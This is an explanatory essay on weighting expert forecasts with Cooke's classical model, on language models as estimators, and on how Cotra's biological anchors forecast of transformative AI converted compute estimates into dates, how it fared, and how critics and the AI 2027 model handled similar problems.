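Experts are most useful where there are no data, so an analyst can rarely check a panel's answers to the questions of real interest. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, calculating weights from some of the seed questions and testing the pooled distribution on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights. In 26 of 33 studies, performance weights did better than equal weights on the product of the calibration and information scores.

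Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 42 of them because they produced narrower distributions. But their average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, so a decision-maker who cares most about avoiding surprises could reasonably prefer equal weights.

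Pooling itself also improves calibration considerably. Hanea and Nane examined 74 studies, each with one equally weighted pool and two performance-weighted ones. Of these pools, 6.7% had calibration scores below 0.05, compared with 73% of the individual experts in an overlapping set of studies.

Earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

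Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the record has equal numbers of heads and tails. If each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave the record, the weights are equal and the pooled forecast is 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the pool gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. Removing a head instead favours the second expert by the same amount, so the method always shifts weight towards whoever did worse on the missing question.

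The bias is real, but larger test sets have problems too. Most studies have so few seed questions that removing a fifth of them can change the weights drastically. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received weight in at least one split, and for seven of them the weight varied between 0 and 1 across splits. Cross-validation therefore supports the general method more than the weights in any one study.

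Researchers also disagree about whether some experts are consistently better than others. In *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, Lin and Wang found that experts differed less than questions did, and concluded that selecting experts with seed questions might help little. Lin and Bier thought much of the apparent difference between questions was noise, and their results supported weighting experts unequally.

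Cooke and colleagues tested whether experts differ only by luck by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If so, the shuffled panels should look like the real one. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels, while luck alone would produce two or three such studies. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better on seed questions, but it doesn't show that they are also better on the questions of interest.

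Performance weights did better than equal weights on four of the five measures that Rongen and colleagues compared, so the choice of calibration score matters less than one might expect. The fifth, the continuous ranked probability score, rewards ranges that are too wide and does not detect a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. The standard score still has the weakness of assuming that seed questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for cases where they are not.

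### Language models as experts

Language models cost less to consult than a panel of people, but they can be overconfident too. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked several models for estimates of population statistics with 95% intervals. The intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but extra reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy or calibration, and web search made some already accurate models worse.

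An adjustment called conformal prediction worked well. It widens a model's intervals by an amount based on the model's errors on questions with known answers. Like Cooke's model, it needs known answers to questions similar to the ones of interest.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports better results from a structured process in which language-model agents replace a panel of experts. The agents' estimates were accurate and calibrated across three benchmarks and three reproduced expert studies, and they responded to new evidence. The two papers tested different tasks, so they don't establish that structure alone explains the better results. For brain compute, treating ten models as ten independent experts would also be a mistake, because they have probably learned from many of the same papers.

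### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

Suppose n experts each estimate the logarithm of a quantity, their errors have the same standard deviation σ, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average estimate includes n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For independent experts, the variance would be σ²/n. The number of independent experts who would give the same precision is therefore

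n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler published this result in 1985. With 30 experts and a correlation of 0.5, it gives 30/15.5 = 1.9, so the panel is worth about two independent experts.

| Correlation between errors | Independent experts that 30 are worth | Maximum for a panel of any size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
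| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.5, doubling the panel to 60 would barely help, but adding two experts with different training and sources could help a lot.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. Cooke and colleagues cite research that found very few experts in older studies had strongly correlated errors. Errors may be more correlated among experts on brain compute, because they all depend on the same few measurements and the same unsettled theories of what a neuron computes. Nobody can measure the correlation for this question without knowing the true answer.

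### Selection and overlap in the brain estimates

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts but did not try to choose a representative sample. He warns that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to lower FLOP/s estimates. For instance, other interviewees recommended some of them, and all had to be willing to discuss the subject.

If the people available for interview give estimates that are an order of magnitude too low on average, interviewing more of them won't correct the error. This bias is a different problem from correlated random errors, and the formula for n_eff doesn't measure it. A better remedy is to seek out neuroscientists who think the usual estimates leave out too much.

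In a later online discussion, a commenter who had spent a few months on the question reported an estimate centred on about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's. The commenter had used different sources and reasoning, so the agreement is more informative than a repetition of Carlsmith's argument. But the two estimates may not be fully independent, because different papers can share assumptions, such as the idea that most of the computation happens when spikes arrive.

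Suppose both estimates have a σ of 2.34, the figure for the log-normal fitted to Carlsmith's credences. If they were independent, averaging their logarithms would reduce σ to 1.65. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to only 1.3 independent estimates and σ falls only to 2.03, so the range should stay wide even if their medians agree.

Overlap can also exaggerate the support for high estimates. The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) suggested about 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹⁴ synapses, and said his estimate would be much lower without learning and memory. He also noted that Carlsmith had interviewed him, so treating their figures as independent might count some of the same evidence twice. The overlap is only partial, because Carlsmith interviewed many other people, but anyone collecting published estimates should check who advised whom.

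### What could replace seed questions?

Cooke's model can't be applied directly to brain compute because no closely similar question has a known answer. Carlsmith gathered opinions through conversations, without scoring percentiles, so his interviews can't be used to weight experts by performance.

Studies in other fields have faced the same obstacle. Hanea and Nane describe one about the effects of a parasite on a species of oyster. The combination was new and there were no data on it, so the analysts wrote seed questions about other combinations of parasites and oysters. Several kinds of question could play this role for brain compute:

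- What synapse density or average firing rate will a forthcoming study report for a particular brain region?
- How many FLOP/s will a neural network need to predict the spikes of a newly studied type of neuron, to a stated accuracy?
- How much computation will a simulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish need to reproduce a specified behaviour?

The first kind would be the easiest to settle, but it tests only knowledge of the factors, which account for little of the total uncertainty. The other two are closer to the main dispute, over how much biological detail a model needs, but their answers could take years. A failed simulation might also show only that the researchers had the wrong software.

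Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for most panels, in the same format as the questions of interest. They caution that nobody yet knows how well experts' performance carries over from neighbouring subjects. A high score on questions about fruit flies would be some reason to trust an expert's range for the human brain, but not enough reason to give that expert nearly all the weight.

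Until someone runs such a panel, equal weights are a sensible default for experts with similar knowledge. A forecaster could group experts who rely on the same sources and give each group the same total weight, so that an argument doesn't count for more just because more people repeat it.

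## How did the biological anchors forecast turn uncertain compute into dates, and how has it fared?

Even a large error in a compute estimate may not move a forecast date much. If affordable computing power grows tenfold every few years, an estimate ten times too high makes the date only a few years late. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra relied on this to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, then worked out when a single project could afford it. Her median date, around 2050, now looks roughly 20 years too late, mainly because progress was much faster than she assumed.

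### From a brain to a training run

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) starts from Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for brain compute. Cotra expected artificial networks to be less efficient than the brain, so she raised this tenfold, to 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is the time to read three or four words.

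That figure is the cost of running the model. The cost of training it is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. K × P^α is the number of training examples, with K and α estimated from existing networks. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second. Learning to run a company might have a horizon of a year.

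An estimate of about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, based on existing networks, turns F = 10¹⁶ into P = 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, from one of Cotra's examples, the model needs 6.5 × 10¹⁴ training examples, or about two per parameter. If each example lasts 8.8 subjective hours, training takes about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Her simulation, which varies the terms, gives a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP for this case.

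Model size affects this product twice, because a larger model takes more compute to run and also needs more training examples. Training compute is proportional to F × F^0.8 = F^1.8, so the tenfold adjustment for inefficiency raises it 63-fold. The exponent also multiplies the uncertainty, measured in orders of magnitude, by 1.8. Cotra allowed about three orders of magnitude in either direction for how the model might compare with the brain. If that is a 90% interval, σ is 1.8 orders of magnitude for model size and 3.3 for training compute.

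### The six anchors

Cotra did not know which biological comparison was the right one, so she used six. The medians in the table assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median, FLOP | Weight | Shape on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | Skewed bell curve with a long upper tail |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | Wide distribution for model size, flat one for horizon |
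| Genome | Brain-sized network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | As above, but narrower |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | As for short horizon |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% | As for short horizon |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | Skewed bell curve with a long lower tail |
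| None of these | Requirement higher than every anchor predicts | Not estimated | 10% | Placeholder |

The three horizon anchors together have 65% of the weight. Each horizon range is log-uniform and spans three orders of magnitude. This adds little to the spread within an anchor, raising σ from 3.3 to about 3.4, but the three ranges together span a factor of a billion. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

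Her case for long horizons starts from the fact that people learn new skills far more efficiently than networks do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players reach a high level in a few years. Evolution probably selected brains for this ability over many generations, each lasting months or years. Training a network to learn as efficiently might therefore require judging each version of it over a similar period.

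Cotra also saw reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can reward an action because it is likely to help later, without waiting for the result. Short steps of reasoning can combine into long chains, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota learned with a horizon of about two minutes, yet it beat people at games that last about 20 minutes. Cotra thought these effects would probably reduce a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude, so she gave the medium range the most weight.

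The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than over brains. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and the horizon anchors have 400,000 times as many parameters. Cotra was sceptical, partly because a mouse has a genome of similar size. If the anchor were right, training a mouse-sized network to pick up new video games as quickly as a person would have cost only a few million dollars in 2020, and nobody had done it.

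For the lifetime anchor, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over a billion seconds is 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times as much as AlphaStar used. Cotra multiplied this by a distribution with a median of 1,000 and a σ of 5 orders of magnitude, because networks were already using far more data than people do. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text and still couldn't do most language-based jobs.

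For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed an average population of 10²¹ animals, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's that performs 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. She again used a distribution with a σ of 5, but this time put most of its spread on the low side because engineers might need far less computation than natural selection used.

### Cutting the low end and mixing the anchors

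Some of the distributions gave substantial probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford. Cotra reasoned that if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative system already. She removed all probability below 10²³ FLOP and left everything above 10²⁷ unchanged. Between those points, the share she removed fell evenly on the log scale, so half the probability at 10²⁵ remained. This eliminated about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and it raised the lifetime anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

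Cotra then averaged the distributions into a mixture using the weights in the table, despite the objection in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. Nobody could say how much computation the final 10% required, so she assumed that in those cases transformative AI would not arrive this century. She thought 25% would also be defensible.

The six anchors' medians have a weighted average logarithm of 34.6, almost the same as the medium-horizon anchor's 34.5. Those medians vary with a σ of 3.5 orders of magnitude, about the same as the uncertainty within a horizon anchor. Using only the medium-horizon anchor would therefore barely move the centre of the forecast but would remove roughly half of its variance.

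### From compute to years

If growth is steady, the conversion to a date is

years = (log of compute needed − log of compute available) ÷ growth per year

with base-10 logarithms and growth in orders of magnitude. Suppose the gap is 10 orders of magnitude and growth is 0.4 a year. The wait is 25 years. Adding 2 to the requirement, a factor of 100, lengthens the wait by 5 years. Doubling the growth rate to 0.8 shortens it by 12.5 years.

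An error in the compute requirement moves the date by the same number of years whatever the gap, but an error in the growth rate scales the whole wait, so it matters more when the gap is large. If the requirement has a σ of 3.5 orders of magnitude and growth is exactly 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the 90% interval for the wait is 11 to 39 years. If the requirement is known exactly and growth is log-normal with a σ of 0.2 orders of magnitude, the interval is 12 to 53 years. Uncertainty of a factor of 1.6 in the growth rate therefore makes the date at least as uncertain as a factor of 3,000 in the requirement.

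In 2022, Epoch AI summarized Cotra's three sources of growth. The rates in the last column follow from her doubling and halving times.

| Source of growth | Assumption | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | Price halves every 2.5 years, levelling off after 6 orders of magnitude | 0.12 |
| More spending | Largest training run doubles in cost every 2 years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP | 0.15 |
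| Better algorithms | Compute needed halves every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit of 2 to 5 orders of magnitude | 0.09 to 0.15 |

Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion and a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor requires 7.9 orders of magnitude more. Closing that gap at 0.42 orders of magnitude a year would take 19 years.

The limits on growth lengthen the wait for the more demanding anchors. Spending reaches 1% of GDP in about 2042 and can then grow only as fast as the economy. Treating each limit as a sudden stop, and counting algorithmic progress from 2025, gives these approximate dates for the anchors' medians:

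| Anchor | Date when its median becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 |
| Short horizon | 2037 |
| Genome | 2044 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 2063 |
| Evolution | 2078 |

By 2045, algorithmic progress for the medium-horizon anchor has also reached its assumed limit. Growth is then only 0.13 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 7.5 years, compared with 2.4 before. This slow growth and the 10% of cases without a date help explain why the full forecast has a later median than the table might suggest. The forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

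When Ajeya Cotra released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many of its inputs were poorly known. In August 2022, she moved her own median date earlier, to 2040.

### Which input failed

The most detailed assessment so far is Scott Alexander's essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of a later version of the model with data from Epoch AI. Tom Davidson had built that version to include AI speeding up its own development.

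The comparison uses effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year (0.56 orders of magnitude), but it grew 10.7-fold (1.03 orders of magnitude). Both forecasters were close on spending and hardware prices, though they left out the trend towards longer training runs. The largest error was in algorithms. Cotra expected them to improve by about 30% a year, but they became three times as efficient each year. This error accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude.

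GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, 11.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon median. By the conversion formula, that gap closes in 2031 at 1.03 orders of magnitude a year and in 2041 at 0.56. The rest of the delay in Cotra's forecast came from slower growth after 2025, when her assumptions multiply to at most 2.6-fold a year, and from the limits on each source of growth. When Crox ran Davidson's model with Epoch's numbers, it gave 2030 as the date for human-level AI.

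Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation successive image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The amount halved every 16 months, which means efficiency rose 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, a halving every 2 to 3.5 years, because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow image test but not for transformative AI. The study's rate accounts for about 70% of the error in the algorithms input, and her adjustment accounts for the rest. Alexander explains that algorithmic progress is much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

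Cotra said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Some readers suspected that a forecaster who got an uncomfortably early date would have adjusted other inputs until the date looked respectable. Alexander doubts this, because there was almost no other research on algorithmic progress to choose from. But Cotra still had to choose how much to lower the measured rate, and she acknowledged that others might reasonably raise it.

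More recent evidence points even more strongly to algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, twice the rate in Alexander's comparison. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than a quarter of the 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Cotra expected the largest run of 2025 to use.

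Six years of algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by about 730 at threefold a year and by about 47,000 at sixfold. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 is therefore equivalent to one of between 7 × 10²⁸ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the lifetime anchor's median, just below the short-horizon anchor's, and four to six orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor's. The range is wide because a twofold disagreement about annual progress compounds to 64-fold over six years.

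Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor has already failed, because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and are still not transformative. He relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which showed that models were approaching day-long tasks when he wrote. But METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, while Cotra's is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training. A model that learned mainly by predicting the next word, which is a short horizon in Cotra's sense, can still complete long tasks. METR's results may therefore be evidence that short-horizon training can achieve a lot, although developers now also train models with rewards for completing whole tasks.

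### Why a fixed growth rate made the forecast too confident

Cotra gave the compute requirement a very wide distribution but used single values for how fast compute prices fell and algorithms improved. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that the single values made the model overconfident. His own version had a median date of 2036.

In the earlier example, with a gap of 10 orders of magnitude, a σ of 3.5 for the requirement and growth of exactly 0.4, the chance of waiting less than ten years is 4%. Giving the growth rate a σ of 0.2 raises this to 9% without changing the median of either input. In Cotra's forecast, dates before 2030 had a probability of about 8%.

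Forecasters could have tested these inputs separately. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that, in a tournament on existential risk, forecasters with strong track records differed substantially from Cotra on hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency. This disagreement is a reason to put a distribution on each rate. The tournament had no question about the 2020 compute requirement, which is much harder to check against events.

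### A starting point without a date

A few weeks after Alexander's essay, *Open Thread 422* on his blog highlighted a comment by David Schneider-Joseph about the efficiency adjustment. Cotra had compared human technology with nature in several fields, for example dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. According to Schneider-Joseph, she concluded that AI would be 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. He objected that most of these comparisons had little to do with the machine-learning algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

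The model in Cotra's calculation is only one order of magnitude above the brain, so the figure of 2.5 overstates her adjustment to the horizon anchors. The difference is important because each order of magnitude in model size adds 1.8 orders of magnitude to training compute. At a growth rate of 0.42 orders of magnitude a year, an adjustment of 1 delays the date by about 4 years, while an adjustment of 2.5 would add 4.5 orders of magnitude and delay it by about 11 years.

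The objection about timing applies to either figure. Cotra's forecast lowers the compute requirement each year as algorithms improve, so it needs an estimate of how good they were in a particular year. If the comparison with kidneys and leaves describes human engineering in general, it gives no reason to count improvements from 2020. Counting from 2000, with the requirement halving every two years, would reduce the 2020 requirement by three orders of magnitude, which is the total improvement she allowed for the medium-horizon anchor. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

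Some of her evidence doesn't have this problem. She based the ratio of computation to parameters, the number of training examples and the low-end cutoff on the neural networks of the time.

### Do biological quantities tell us anything about AI?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method altogether in 2021. Brains and AI systems use computation differently, so in his view the amount that a brain or evolution used doesn't usefully constrain how much an AI system needs. A better algorithm can change the requirement by many orders of magnitude. He also thought researchers would look for new approaches if the existing one was going to take until the 2050s. Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) notes that Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did but gave few numbers, apart from a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030.

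Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that much of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. He valued the framework mainly for setting bounds on the date and did not expect it to pinpoint one. He argued that if training one enormous model by brute force, using known methods, will probably become affordable this century, then transformative AI will probably arrive this century, and a cleverer method would only make it arrive sooner.

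This defence works better for late dates than for early ones. Even the evolution anchor becomes affordable before 2100 on Cotra's assumptions, so her forecast gave a good reason to take AI this century seriously. It gave a much weaker reason to think AI would not arrive by 2030, because the compute actually required could be far below an upper bound.

The upper bound also omits the computation needed to simulate an environment. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that animals evolved in a rich physical world, but the anchor counts only the computation in their brains. Simulating a suitable world could take far more computing resources than storing text or running an Atari game. Someone who wants a firm upper bound would have to include those resources or show that a simpler environment is enough.

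A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong, also from February 2026, sides with Yudkowsky. It accepts that multiplying rough guesses can work because the errors partly cancel, but only when the forecaster has some grasp of each factor. It argues that the amount of computation in individual nematodes has no bearing on how humans evolved, so including it shows that the process for generating anchors was no longer grounded in reality. The middle anchor isn't trustworthy just because the high and low ones may cancel out.

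The point about cancelling is sound. The average of the anchors falls near the medium-horizon estimate because of the medians and weights that Cotra chose, and no independent measurement confirms it. However, forecasters now get early dates from corrected versions of the model by using roughly the same requirement with a faster growth rate. The requirement remains untested and will be hard to judge until someone builds a transformative system.

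Alexander and the LessWrong reply also differ on whether Yudkowsky's new approach has arrived. Since 2024, developers have greatly improved results by letting models do more computation while answering a question (test-time compute). The reply counts this as the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted, because it improved AI without a matching increase in training compute. Alexander thinks it was too small to count as a new paradigm. In the discussion, one commenter estimated that it gave about two years of progress almost for free, but argued that it soon becomes more expensive than hiring people.

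Where the gain from test-time compute appears matters more to the forecast than what it is called. Cotra's formula could count it as faster algorithmic progress, but she assumed a fixed rate of progress, which ruled out a jump. Yudkowsky's general reasoning was a better guide to the direction of the error, while Cotra's formula made it possible to identify and correct the wrong input.

### How the AI 2027 forecasts handled the same problem

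*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, relied on a timelines model with no biological anchors. One version estimates how many times the length of task that AI can complete must double before AI can do the work of an excellent programmer. The wait is that number multiplied by the time each doubling takes. The model uses log-normal distributions for inputs such as the task length needed and the doubling time, so it avoids Cotra's mistake of fixing the growth rate.

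Like hers, the formula uses a gap on a log scale and a rate of growth, and it too needs an estimate of the endpoint. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team put the horizon for serious self-improvement at a few weeks to a few months, while warning that this might correspond to a very different number on METR's scale.

The authors also allowed for growth that speeds up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The wait is then

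d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10d × (1 − 0.9^n)

This can never exceed 10d, however many doublings are needed. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes five months.

| Doublings needed | Wait with steady doubling | Wait with accelerating doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| 40 | 200 months | 49 months |

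Going from 20 doublings to 40 makes the required task a million times longer. This delays the forecast date by more than eight years if every doubling takes the same time, but by only five months if the doublings accelerate. A wide log-normal distribution for the task length therefore has little effect on the date when the forecast assumes accelerating doublings.

A pseudonymous critic, titotal, made this a central complaint in a long 2025 review. Titotal argued that the accelerating curve had little support from theory or past data, yet affected the forecast so strongly that the starting level of AI ability hardly mattered. Simulating thousands of draws from log-normal inputs covered within-model uncertainty in detail, but it could not correct for a doubtful formula, and most of the uncertainty was between models.

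The authors replied that accelerating growth was plausible, and one of them had put its probability at 45% even before allowing for AI's help with research. They also defended publishing an imperfect model, because it showed where their dates came from and let people like titotal find faults. Their revised model, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three years later than the original. Most of that change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point.
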